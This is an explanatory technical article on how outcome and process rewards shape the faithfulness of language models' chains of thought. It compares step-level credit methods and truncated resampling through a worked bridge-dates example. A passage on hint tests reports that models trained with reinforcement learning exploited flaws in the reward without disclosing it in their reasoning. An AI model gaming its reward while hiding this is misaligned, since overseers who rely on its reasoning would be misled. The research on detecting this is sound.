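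The results also varied with model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores for both causal importance and sufficiency on most tasks. In one geometry example, apparently from this model, the chain went from an explanation of a triangle's altitudes to only a statement of which formula to use. For Qwen2.5-7B, causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks, but sufficiency generally improved.

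Size may not be the cause, though. The researchers chose tasks that the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, could sometimes do, so they would tend to be harder for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and easier for the 7-billion one. Llama-3.2-3B, which is about the same size as Qwen2.5-3B, also ended with low scores. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, Llama's whole chain of thought became "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

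Unlike the DeepSeek students and the small Qwen3 models, these models had not been trained to write long chains of reasoning before the reinforcement learning. To test whether this mattered, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They first fine-tuned the model on chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, and then applied the reinforcement learning.

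Without these examples, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at about 0.65. Accuracy also improved with enough examples. Whether an outcome reward worsens or improves a model's reasoning can therefore depend on what the model learned first. Small reasoning models may do better than Yu and colleagues' main results suggest, since most are first trained on distilled reasoning chains.

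### Does training make models disclose more?

Hint tests measure whether a model discloses a hint in its reasoning, rather than whether it relies on the hint. Anthropic's 2025 study included a reinforcement-learning experiment with outcome rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) reports that faithfulness in that experiment improved at first, then levelled off well before the model disclosed every hint. When training led the model to exploit flaws in the reward more often, it didn't become more likely to disclose this in its reasoning.

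One advantage of rewarding only the answer is that it doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look good. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model that grades the whole chain can favour reasoning that merely sounds plausible.

Xiong and colleagues found a similar rise and plateau in smaller models. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student and Qwen3-4B for 800 steps, rewarding only accuracy and format. A second model was given the chains and classified each answer as influenced by a hint or not. Their score is the share of influenced answers it classified correctly multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it classified correctly.

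The table shows the average change for the two models.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The way the researchers calculated these changes exaggerates the plateau. The first column uses the best score from early training, and the second compares later scores with that best. Even if scores varied at random with no trend, the best early score would tend to be higher than the starting score, and later gains would look small by comparison. The differences between types of training data are harder to explain by the method of calculation.

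Higher scores were associated with a narrower range of outputs and more attention to the prompt. Models whose answers paid more attention to the chain tended to score lower, so the higher scores didn't seem to come from relying more on the reasoning. A model that attends closely to its prompt may be more likely to mention a hint in it, whether or not it needs the rest of its chain. Training could therefore make models mention hints more often while reducing the chain's effect on their answers.

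Training on harder questions also lowered this score. The DeepSeek student averaged 0.39 after training on mathematics problems that it usually solved, but 0.21 after training on problems that it solved at most half the time. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the student solved too few of the hard problems for training to produce consistent reasoning. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves most on tasks where training greatly improves accuracy.

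The findings on length are harder to reconcile. Xiong and colleagues found that the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29 when they raised the limit on training outputs from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. Yet in Yu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, longer chains had much higher causal importance, with a correlation of 0.7. A longer chain may have more influence on the answer while making the influence of a hint harder to spot.

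### When measures point in opposite directions

Comparisons between finished models don't settle the question either. Basu and Chakraborty report that reinforcement learning for reasoning was the strongest predictor of process faithfulness in their sample, although Grok and Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. They argue that size doesn't explain the pattern, citing a 32-billion-parameter R1 model that was more faithful than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. But an R1 model of that size must be one of the distilled models, which were trained without reinforcement learning.

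Tracking one model through training avoids this problem. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) did this for models that reason about images and found that their faithfulness often declined as they were trained for accuracy.

Which of two models looks more faithful can depend on the measure. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's chains mentioned the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and the student's 54.3%. The paper also measured how much each model's answer probabilities shifted when its chain was hidden, and by this measure the student looked more faithful.

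Jia and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the second measure because they take acknowledging the hint as the standard. But both results could be right if the student depends more on its chain while disclosing less in it. Causal importance is similar to the second measure, since it also compares the model's answer probabilities with and without part of the chain. A drop in causal importance during training is therefore evidence that a model is using its chain less, but not that it is disclosing less in it.

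## How does a process reward model penalise a single step?

A process reward model gives each step in a chain of thought its own score, and the training method turns that score into a separate advantage for the tokens in the step. Training can then make a hallucinated step less likely and the sound steps in the same rollout more likely. Whether this happens depends on the formula used to calculate the advantage. When a hallucinated step comes before a right answer, some methods penalise it, some only give it less credit, and one does neither.

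The scores measure context faithfulness for questions about a passage and whether a step is correct in mathematics, but they don't measure process faithfulness in either case.

### From checking sums to checking sentences

Process reward models come from work on mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label the individual steps of solutions to math problems, and trained a model to predict the labels. Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* estimated them from rollouts, in which a model finished the solution several times from a given step. The step got a good label if the rollouts reached the right answer. This reduces human labor but not computation. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues estimate that training with process reward models takes more than 20 times as many rollouts as scoring only final answers.

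Labels estimated this way would miss the error in the bridge example. The false step "The Oak Bridge opened in 1950" leads to the right answer, "Elm", as reliably as a step with the true date, so it would get a good label. The label measures whether a step helps reach the answer, and in open-book question answering a step can help even when the source text doesn't support it.

For example, ZaandaTeika's *Qwen2.5-1.5B-SHARP-Step*, on Hugging Face, is a math model with 1.5 billion parameters and an extra output layer. The user puts a marker after each step of a solution, and at each marker the model outputs the probability that the step is correct. If a problem about a girl who sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May is solved in three steps, the model outputs three numbers between 0 and 1. The question and solution are the model's only input, and they are enough to check that 48 /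 2 = 24, but a judge also needs the passage to check the Oak Bridge's opening date.

Even with the passage, the judge must still interpret each sentence, which is harder to automate than checking arithmetic. Pham and colleagues note that models trained to score math and code generalise poorly to text, and before GRACE, no dataset had human labels for each step of reasoning over a supplied text. Methods for open-book questions therefore use existing models as judges. Li and Ng use a general language model, Gui and colleagues use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Nie and colleagues use HHEM-2.1, Vectara's hallucination detector.

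### Turning verdicts into advantages

Once a judge has scored every step, the simplest option is to combine the scores into one number per rollout. Step-GRPO does this for two math models with 1.5 billion parameters, giving early steps extra weight and adding the result to the rewards for accuracy and format. A rollout with a bad step then gets a lower reward than one without, but every token in the rollout still has the same advantage, so the bad step is penalised no more than the good ones.

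Nie and colleagues describe Li and Ng's method, FSPO, as if it worked like this. They write that it averages the step scores and gives only a coarse score for the whole chain. That is accurate for the first half of the method. Each sentence gets a score *v* of +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither. The reward for the rollout is

*r* = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + average of *v* over all sentences

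and GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage *A* for each rollout. But FSPO then adjusts the advantage of each sentence:

- if *v* = +1, the sentence gets |*A*|
- if *v* = −1, the sentence gets −|*A*|
- if *v* = 0, the sentence keeps *A*

So a contradicted sentence never has a positive advantage, whatever the answer. FSPO does penalise single steps, contrary to Nie and colleagues' description.

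Their own method, one of the two called FaithRL, gives each sentence a reward directly:

- if the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1
- if the answer is right, a supported sentence gets +1 and a hallucinated one gets −1

The final answer gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the researchers subtract small penalties for repetitive or redundant sentences. The advantage of a token is its reward minus the mean reward of all tokens in all the rollouts for that question. They don't divide the difference by the standard deviation.

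Gui and colleagues' FaithRL starts from the answer. Before training, they measure the share of questions that the model gets right, *x*₀, and the share on which it gives a hallucinated answer, *y*₀. The reward for a rollout is then

- +*y*₀ if the answer is right, which includes "I don't know" when the documents don't contain the answer
- 0 if the model says "I don't know" to a question it could have answered
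- −*x*₀ for any other answer

GRPO turns this into an advantage *A*, and the method multiplies *A* by a factor *m* for each step:

- if *A* is positive, *m* = 1 for a faithful step and α for an unfaithful one
- if *A* is zero or negative, *m* = α for a faithful step and 1 for an unfaithful one

The researchers choose the coefficient α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 treats all steps alike, and α = 0 gave the best results. The factor *m* is never negative, so it can shrink an advantage but never reverse its sign.

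Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use their judge only to locate the first error in a solution. They argue that raw step scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows what score a step ought to have, but that people can agree on where a solution first goes wrong. They take the first error to be the first step that a 7-billion-parameter math judge scores below 0.8, a threshold they tuned on a benchmark for locating errors. Every token of a rollout with a right answer gets a credit of 1. In a rollout with a wrong answer, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. (In practice they credit slightly less than the full stretch before the error, to stop the model from splitting its steps.) A token's advantage is its credit minus the group's average, in which each rollout counts equally. They tested this only on mathematics, with models of 4 and 8 billion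 parameters.

The table applies these formulas to the four bridge rollouts from the GRPO example. Rollout A gives a false date, 1950, but the right answer, and B has no errors. C swaps the two dates and gets the answer wrong. D has both dates right but concludes that the Oak Bridge opened first. For simplicity, all sentences have the same length, the judge makes no mistakes, and the calculation leaves out the answer tokens and repetition penalties. The judge checks each sentence on its own, so it passes the conclusion of rollout A.

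| Step | Supported? | Outcome reward only | FSPO | +1 or −1 per sentence (Nie) | Scaled, α = 0.25 (Gui) | Scaled, α = 0 (Gui) | Credit up to first error (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Elm opened in 1904 | Yes | +1 | +0.59 | +1.17 | +1 | +1 | +0.42 |
| A2: Oak opened in 1950 | No | +1 | −0.59 | −0.83 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.42 |
| A3: So Elm opened first | Yes | +1 | +0.59 | +1.17 | +1 | +1 | +0.42 |
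| D1: Elm opened in 1904 | Yes | −1 | +0.29 | −0.83 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.08 |
| D2: Oak opened in 1911 | Yes | −1 | +0.29 | −0.83 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.08 |
| D3: So Oak opened first | No | −1 | −0.29 | −0.83 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |

The methods scale their rewards differently, so only the signs and the comparisons within a column mean much.

### When the answer is right

Under Nie and colleagues' method, the group has 12 sentences. Five get +1 (two in rollout A and three in B) and seven get −1, so the mean is −2/12, or about −0.17. The sentence with the false date in rollout A therefore has an advantage of −1 + 0.17 = −0.83, and the sound sentences on either side of it each have +1.17. The penalty applies to the whole sentence, including the harmless words "The Oak Bridge opened in".

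The outcome reward made "1950" more probable, while its effects on "1911" cancelled out. The process reward instead favours "1911", the correct year, which gets +1.17 in rollout B and −0.83 in rollout D, for a net +0.33. "1950" gets −0.83.

Gui and colleagues' method gives the false date an advantage of +0.25 if α is 0.25, and 0 if α is 0. The correct year gets a higher total in this group, with +1 in rollout B and at worst −0.25 in D, so the false date can become less likely relative to the correct year without being penalised.

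That only works if some rollouts contain the true date and the rollouts differ in their answers. Suppose all four are copies of rollout A, with the false date and the right answer. Their outcome rewards are equal, so *A* is 0 for each, and it stays 0 when multiplied by *m*. FSPO also gives no signal here, because all four rollouts have the same total reward. Under Nie and colleagues' method, the mean is 1/3, so the false date gets −1.33 and the other sentences get +0.67. This case should become more common as training raises accuracy, since more groups will contain only right answers.

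Nie and colleagues' penalty is also weakest on hard questions. Suppose only one of eight rollouts reaches the right answer, and one of that rollout's three sentences is hallucinated. The group's mean reward is then −0.83, so the hallucinated sentence gets an advantage of only −0.17, while the sound ones get +1.83. If all eight rollouts are right and only one of their 24 sentences is hallucinated, that sentence gets −1.92. Even when only one rollout in eight is right, the penalty is an improvement on the outcome reward, which reinforces every sentence of that rollout with an advantage of 2.65.

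FSPO has a different gap, because its written rule punishes only sentences that contradict the evidence. If a claim merely lacks support, like the GRACE example about where Mario Bava died, *v* is 0 and the sentence keeps the rollout's positive advantage. Such claims were the most common error on GRACE's Wikipedia questions. A language model judge might still mark some of them as contradictions, though the rule doesn't require this. Nie and colleagues and Gui and colleagues use two-way verdicts, so they count an unsupported claim as a hallucination.

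Li and Ng also did not design their verdicts for text given to the model. They are interested in factual accuracy, so they check sentences against evidence associated with the question, such as Wikipedia snippets. To compare FSPO with their own method, Nie and colleagues changed FSPO's prompt so that the model could see the full passage.

The method in *Save the Good Prefix* doesn't help with rollout A, because it doesn't evaluate rollouts that reach the right answer. It addresses only the other fault of outcome rewards, which is that they penalise sound steps that come before a wrong answer.

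### When the answer is wrong

In rollout D, both dates are correct and only the conclusion is wrong. Nie and colleagues' method doesn't use the judge's verdicts here, so all three sentences get −0.83, as they would in a rollout where everything was made up. Gui and colleagues' method gives the conclusion the full penalty. It reduces the penalty on the dates if α is 0.25 and removes it if α is 0.

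The harsher rule does less damage than it might seem to, because when the same sound sentence appears in both right and wrong rollouts, its gains in the right ones offset its losses in the wrong ones. It does real damage when a sound step appears mostly in failed attempts, for instance because the model has found a valid approach that it can't yet finish. Tying the step rewards to a right answer also stops a model from earning them by reciting the passage and then answering at random.

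Nie and colleagues' rule gives no step-level signal when every rollout gets a question wrong. Every token then has a reward of −1, so the mean is also −1 and every advantage is 0. The judge's verdicts therefore have no effect, even though it could distinguish a chain with one bad inference from a chain of invented steps.

Liu and colleagues designed their method for such questions. If all four rollouts are copies of D, the two dates each get an advantage of +0.17 and the false conclusion gets −0.33. In the mixed group in the table, the dates get −0.08 because their credit of 0.5 is below the group's average of 0.58. The researchers describe a version that prevents this by never letting the advantage of a credited step fall below zero. They recommend it for models that already produce good partial solutions.

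Their evidence that such steps are worth saving comes partly from 3,000 wrong rollouts. Of these, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average 34% of the steps came before the first error. They also sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 questions from the 2025 AIME competition, then sampled 32 continuations from the correct beginning of each wrong solution. On 8 of the questions, all 32 original solutions were wrong but at least one continuation succeeded.

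That comparison favours the continuations, because there could be as many as 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them for a question. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 32 attempts 97% of the time, but it will succeed at least once in 1,024 fresh attempts 64% of the time. A fair test would compare equal numbers of continuations and fresh attempts.

FSPO goes furthest in rewarding sound steps, since both dates in rollout D get a positive advantage. Oddly, though, the size of that advantage depends on how far the rollout is from the group's average in either direction, so a sound sentence can get a larger one in a worse rollout. Suppose rollout C had read "Elm opened in 1904. Oak opened in 1890. So Oak opened first." The sentence about the Elm Bridge would get +1.30, compared with +0.56 in rollout D, which has only one false sentence.

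Li and Ng argue that their step scores also free a model stuck on a wrong answer. They write that the training signal can't be zero if a rollout contains at least one sentence that the evidence supports or contradicts. This doesn't hold in the case they analyse, where the model always gives the same wrong output. All its rollouts would have the same total reward, so *A*, |*A*| and −|*A*| would all be 0. FSPO can help if the rollouts share a wrong answer but differ in how much of their reasoning the evidence supports.

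### When the model says "I don't know"

Gui and colleagues' two starting rates, *x*₀ and *y*₀, affect training only when some rollouts decline to answer. If a group contains only right and hallucinated answers, the rewards take only two values, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the size of the gap between them. The table therefore needed no values for the two rates.

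With refusals, the weights set how sure the model should be before it answers. Suppose that the documents contain the answer and the model has a chance *p* of getting it right. Answering earns *py*₀ − (1 − *p*)*x*₀ on average, and refusing earns 0. So answering pays only if

*p* > *x*₀ / (*x*₀ + *y*₀)

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 59.2% of the MuSiQue test questions correctly and hallucinated on 16.3%. At those rates, it should answer only if it has at least a 78% chance of being right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 54.1% correctly and hallucinated on 32.8%, so its threshold is lower, at 62%, even though it is less reliable.

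The expected reward of the untrained model is *x*₀*y*₀ − *y*₀*x*₀, which is zero, so the reward measures improvement over the starting point. In one of Gui and colleagues' examples, a model starts with 70% correct answers and 10% hallucinated ones, and after training it has 80% and 20%. Its expected reward falls from 0 to 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.06, even though its accuracy has risen.

They also offer a theorem that compares how three training objectives affect refusals. If training maximises right answers, needless refusals should fall towards zero. If it minimises hallucinated answers, the model should end up refusing everything. If it maximises the share of rollouts that use all the required evidence and nothing else, the rate of needless refusals should settle at a level that depends on the model's ability.

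The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The knowledge base contains enough information to answer every question, and each question has a single smallest set of required evidence.
- A chain that uses all the required evidence always reaches the right answer.
- A chain that uses nothing but required evidence never ends in a hallucinated answer.

Rollout D violates the second and third assumptions, since it uses both opening dates and nothing else but still names the wrong bridge. Gui and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to judge how often these two assumptions hold on MuSiQue. For untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the second held in 72.9% of the relevant cases and the third in 89.5%. After training, the figures were 91.2% and 96.1%. The paper's claim that both hold more than 80% of the time depends on averaging the results before and after training.

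A bigger problem with the proof is that its argument about the first objective also applies to the third. Gui and colleagues argue that under the first objective, any attempt has some chance of earning a reward while a needless refusal has none, so training pushes refusals towards zero. Under the third, an attempt still has some chance of using exactly the required evidence, and a needless refusal still earns nothing. They respond that a model that can't find the evidence gets no reward for trying, but removing the reward for lucky guesses doesn't create a reason to refuse. In the actual method, that reason comes from the penalty of −*x*₀ for a hallucinated answer.

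### How good are the judges?

These calculations all assumed a perfect judge. Nie and colleagues tested HHEM-2.1 on their 200 hand-labelled responses, which the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student wrote to HotpotQA questions. Its recall was 83.25% and its precision was 86.14%. If these figures refer to hallucinated sentences, HHEM-2.1 caught about five in six of them, and about one in seven of the sentences it flagged was not hallucinated.

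The precision and recall figures might not refer to hallucinated sentences, though. Their harmonic mean is 84.7, but the paper reports an F1 of 83.59. Calculating all three scores separately for sound and hallucinated sentences and then averaging them could produce this mismatch. In that case, the share of hallucinations caught could be lower or higher than 83%.

GRACE can be used to compare judges of different sizes. Each judge read the passage, the question, the whole chain and a list of error types, then marked every step as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the average F1 for these verdicts.

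| Judge | Step F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on GRACE | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on GRACE | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on GRACE | 68.6 |

The small judges without special training are worse than their scores suggest. Between 29% and 49% of the test steps are unfaithful, depending on the dataset. If F1 measures how well a judge detects these steps, a judge that flagged every step would average about 55, which is better than either 8-billion-parameter model and close to Qwen3-14B. Some of the gap between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-27B may be due to the newer model generation rather than size.

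Fine-tuning closes most of the gap and needs no new human labels, because the training labels came from larger models that agreed with each other. A 4-billion-parameter judge can therefore do a job that a model twice its size can't do without fine-tuning. The instructions also affect performance. When Pham and colleagues left out the list of error types, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8.

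These scores aren't comparable with those for HHEM-2.1, because the GRACE test consists of chains on which other judges had disagreed. But an experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests that the choice of judge matters a lot. They repeated their training with a weaker judge, Qwen3-8B, in place of HHEM-2.1. Qwen3-1.7B's answer faithful rate was 90.12% before training. It rose to 91.46% with HHEM-2.1 as the judge and fell to 83.36% with Qwen3-8B.

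Better judges need not add much computation. HHEM-2.1 took 13% to 16% of Nie and colleagues' training time. Gui and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters, and their total GPU hours were only 13.7% higher than with ordinary GRPO. The increase was small partly because their ordinary GRPO runs also used this model to grade answers, and partly because the judge processes the documents once and can then reuse that work for each step.

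Their judge requires a list of the necessary evidence, which most real questions lack, whereas HHEM-2.1 requires only the passage. For MuSiQue, they built the list from the dataset's own breakdown of each question into smaller ones. For example, a question about the year a song's writer died becomes two statements, that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. The judge compares each step only with these statements.

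### What happens when the judge is wrong

If the judge misses a hallucinated step before a right answer, that step gets the same positive advantage as a sound one, and training is no better than with an outcome reward. A false alarm does new harm because it penalises a sound step or denies it credit.

False alarms make up a larger share of the penalties as a model hallucinates less. Suppose that a quarter of a model's sentences are hallucinated, and that HHEM-2.1's recall and precision refer to hallucinated sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences, HHEM-2.1 catches 208 of the 250 hallucinated ones and wrongly flags about 33 of the 750 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. If training reduces the hallucinated share to 5% and HHEM-2.1's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it catches about 42 hallucinated sentences and wrongly flags about 42 sound ones, so half of its flags are wrong.

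Random false alarms mostly weaken the signal. The greater danger is a judge that regularly flags one kind of sound sentence. Under Nie and colleagues' method, a sound sentence in a rollout with a right answer has an average reward of 1 − 2*f*, where *f* is the chance of a false alarm. If the mean reward of the group is *b*, training discourages that kind of sentence whenever

*f* > (1 − *b*) / 2

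In the bridge group, where *b* is −0.17, the judge would have to flag the sentence more than 58% of the time, but for a good model with *b* = 0.8, a rate above 10% is enough.

A judge that looks for matching statements in the passage is likely to penalise valid inferences. It may flag "So the Elm Bridge opened first", which follows from comparing two dates but isn't stated in the passage, more often than "The Elm Bridge opened in 1904". The model would then learn to copy facts from the passage and leave out the reasoning that connects them, and its answers would look more faithful when checked sentence by sentence.

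The other methods limit the damage from false alarms differently. In Gui and colleagues' method, a sound step that is wrongly flagged loses some or all of its credit if the final answer is right, but its advantage can't become negative. If the final answer is wrong, the step is exposed to the full penalty. In Liu and colleagues' method, a false alarm in a rollout with a wrong answer removes the credit from the flagged step and every step after it. Rollouts with right answers are unaffected because the method doesn't judge their steps.

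Sentences like "Wait, let me check" make no claim that a passage could support. FSPO scores them as 0, so they keep the advantage of their rollout. Nie and colleagues' evaluation prompt also has a neutral label for them, but their training reward has only two values, +1 for a faithful sentence and −1 for anything else. They don't specify which of these HHEM-2.1 gives to a remark that makes no claim. During training, HHEM-2.1 found a hallucinated sentence in only 10% to 17% of chains, depending on the model. If it flagged every "wait", the share would probably be higher, unless the models had already stopped writing such remarks.

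If the reward model flagged expressions of doubt, the language model would learn to stop checking its work. That could lead to more errors, since von Recum and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when these expressions are removed from their reasoning.

Gui and colleagues explicitly instruct their judge to give a 0, the score for an unfaithful step, to plans, restatements and anything else that adds no new information. With α = 0, a sentence like "Let me check the dates" gets no reward in a rollout with a right answer and the full penalty in one with a wrong answer. Training can therefore directly lower the sentence's probability but never directly raise it, even if the check was useful.

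## How does resampling from a truncated chain of thought work?

Truncated resampling cuts a chain of thought just before its first hallucinated step and has the model continue from there. Training on both versions compares two chains that are identical up to the mistake. Nie and colleagues combine this with step scores from their judge. The scores matter because resampling with an outcome reward alone gives no signal against a hallucinated step that comes before a right answer.

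The target is context faithfulness, because the judge compares each sentence with the passage.

### The procedure

For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight rollouts.
2. The judge, HHEM-2.1, checks each sentence of each chain against the passage.
3. If it finds a hallucinated sentence, the method copies the chain up to that point, leaving out the hallucinated sentence and everything after it.
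4. It adds this sound beginning, called the prefix, to the end of the prompt.
5. The model continues from the prefix to a new answer.
6. If the judge finds no hallucinated sentence, the model instead answers the question once more from scratch.
7. Training uses the eight original rollouts and the eight additional ones.

Each question therefore always produces 16 rollouts. Nie and colleagues also gave ordinary GRPO 16 rollouts per question, to keep the comparison fair.

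In rollout A of the bridge example, the model gives the Oak Bridge's opening year as 1950 instead of 1911 but still correctly answers "Elm". The model resamples from the prefix "The Elm Bridge opened in 1904". The new prompt doesn't mention a mistake, so the model samples a new continuation without deliberately correcting the old one. If it writes "1950" nine times out of ten at this point, it will usually write it again. In rollout C, the first sentence is false, so the prefix is empty and the second attempt is the same as a new rollout.

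### Why this acts as a step-level reward

Let *R* be the reward for the original rollout and *R*′ the reward for the second version. The two versions have the same prefix, so training adds together the two rewards for its tokens. The average reward for the prefix is (*R* + *R*′)/2, and the two endings differ from this average by equal amounts:

old ending: *R* = (*R* + *R*′)/2 − (*R*′ − *R*)/2

new ending: *R*′ = (*R* + *R*′)/2 + (*R*′ − *R*)/2

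If the resampled version earns a higher reward, training reinforces its ending relative to the prefix and discourages the original ending. GRPO also subtracts the group's average from every reward, which leaves the gap between the two endings unchanged.

Suppose the question is how many years passed between the two openings. The original chain uses 1950 and gives the wrong answer, 46, which earns −1. The second version uses 1911 and gives the correct answer, 7, which earns +1. The prefix they share gets the average, 0, while the old ending gets −1 and the new one +1. The false date therefore gets a lower reward than the sound sentence before it, even though only the answers were scored.

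This doesn't work when the question is which bridge opened first. Both versions end with "Elm" and earn 1, so *R*′ − *R* is 0 and the false date gets as much credit as the true one. Nie and colleagues describe resampling as an implicit step-level reward that suppresses hallucinated steps, but with an outcome reward it can do this only if the false step changes the answer. An outcome reward alone is therefore not enough for right answers with hallucinated steps, the cases that motivated their method.

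Their explicit step scores supply it. The original chain scores (1, −1, 1), with the −1 for the false date, and the second version scores (1, 1, 1). If all sentences have the same length, and we leave out the answer tokens and repetition penalties, the mean is 4/6, or about 0.67. Subtracting it gives these advantages:

| Sentence | Original | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| The Elm Bridge opened in 1904 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
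| The Oak Bridge opened in 1950 (original) or 1911 (second version) | −1.67 | +0.33 |
| So the Elm Bridge opened first | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Most of this penalty comes from the scores, which already gave the false sentence −1.33 in a group of identical copies of rollout A. The second version mainly adds a correct sentence for training to reinforce. Without one, lowering the probability of "1950" raises the probability of the alternatives in general, including other wrong years.

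The chain of thought is cut at the start of a sentence, but the two versions of that sentence differ only in the year. The shared words "The Oak Bridge opened in" therefore get −1.67 in one version and +0.33 in the other. Their total is negative, so training discourages them even though they are harmless.

Resampling also reduces a problem with the step scores, which give −1 to every sentence before a wrong answer, even the correct ones. In rollout D, both dates are correct but the model concludes that the Oak Bridge opened first. If the judge flags only the conclusion, the second attempt starts after the two dates. If that attempt reaches the right answer with no hallucinated steps, the dates get +1, which cancels their −1 from the first attempt. The false conclusion still gets −1, and the true one gets +1. Liu and colleagues get a similar result without a second attempt by directly rewarding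 the steps before the first error. As future work, they suggest storing these error-free beginnings and training the model to complete them.

### Ordinary GRPO has implicit step rewards too

The same averaging happens in ordinary GRPO whenever several rollouts begin with the same words. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to a method that rewards each stretch of text separately. The reward for a stretch is the average outcome reward of all rollouts that share the text up to the end of that stretch.

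The proof relies on a token having only one probability after a given text, however many rollouts contain both. If three rollouts share the text and the token, and their advantages are +1, +1 and −1, the total push on the token's probability is +1. Giving each copy the average advantage, +1/3, has the same effect.

The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight and that the model makes only one update per batch, so clipping never applies. The formula (*R* + *R*′)/2 also needs equal weights. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout first, which gives more weight to each token in a shorter rollout, so the prefix's average would lean towards the reward of the shorter version.

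We can apply the theorem to the four original bridge rollouts, with rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rollouts A, B and D share the sentence about the Elm Bridge, and their average reward is 2/3. The average and standard deviation of all four rewards are both 0.5, so the sentence has an implicit advantage of +0.33. B and D both then give 1911, with an average reward of 0.5 and an advantage of 0. Only A gives 1950, which has an advantage of +1. The false date, 1950, gets a higher implicit step reward than 1911 because these rewards depend only on whether the answers are right, as Math-Shepherd's labels do.

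To find out how often rollouts overlap, Sullivan and Koller trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on mathematics with six rollouts per question. All but 12 of 6,700 groups had the branching pattern that produces different step rewards. A few shared opening words are enough to create this pattern, so the figure doesn't show that rollouts usually share whole steps. However, the overlap grew sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off. In truncated resampling, the two versions always share everything before the flagged sentence, so the method doesn't depend on chance overlap.

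Sullivan and Koller also identify a flaw that arises when many rollouts share a beginning. In their example, three of six rollouts begin the same way and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared beginning has an average reward of 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so training makes it less likely even though it led to the best rollout. This effect is also three times as strong because the beginning appears in three rollouts.

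They correct for the repetition by dividing each token's training signal by the number of rollouts that share it. This beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. The DeepSeek student's average accuracy was 55.8% with the correction and 48.4% with ordinary GRPO in one setting, and 57.4% versus 53.9% in another. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 10.0% versus 8.4% in one setting, but 9.7% versus 10.0% in another. These results come from one training run per setting. The correction only partly solves the problem in the example, since the shared beginning still gets a negative advantage.

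Truncated resampling counts every prefix at least twice, so it can have the same problem. If both versions reach a wrong answer, Nie and colleagues' scoring gives their shared prefix −1 both times, even if it is sound.

### Forerunners from mathematics

Returning a model to the middle of its own solution only requires feeding the partial text back in. Two papers from 2024 used this technique on math problems, for different purposes.

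Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) developed *VinePPO* to better estimate how much each step helps. Proximal policy optimization uses a network to predict reward, and GRPO has no such network. For most of training, this network was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, so they replaced it with resampling. From the start of each step, the model writes nine continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value of that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it.

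In rollout A, the model might have a 90% chance of answering correctly both before and after it writes the false date. The advantage of that step would then be 0, so training would neither penalise it nor reinforce it as GRPO does. The estimates are also noisy. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

The model doesn't train on the continuations, which serve only to measure value. Generating them made each training iteration up to five times slower for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as slow for one with 7 billion. But each iteration was more effective, so the smaller model matched the older algorithm's best accuracy in about a third of the time, and the larger one in about two-thirds.

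*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses resampling to create pairs of steps for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one text over another. In a pair of complete solutions, the rejected one often begins with several correct steps, and ordinary DPO discourages those too. Lai and colleagues therefore collected solutions with wrong answers and had GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step. The model then wrote several continuations from the steps before that error. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and used the first new step as the preferred alternative to the wrong one.

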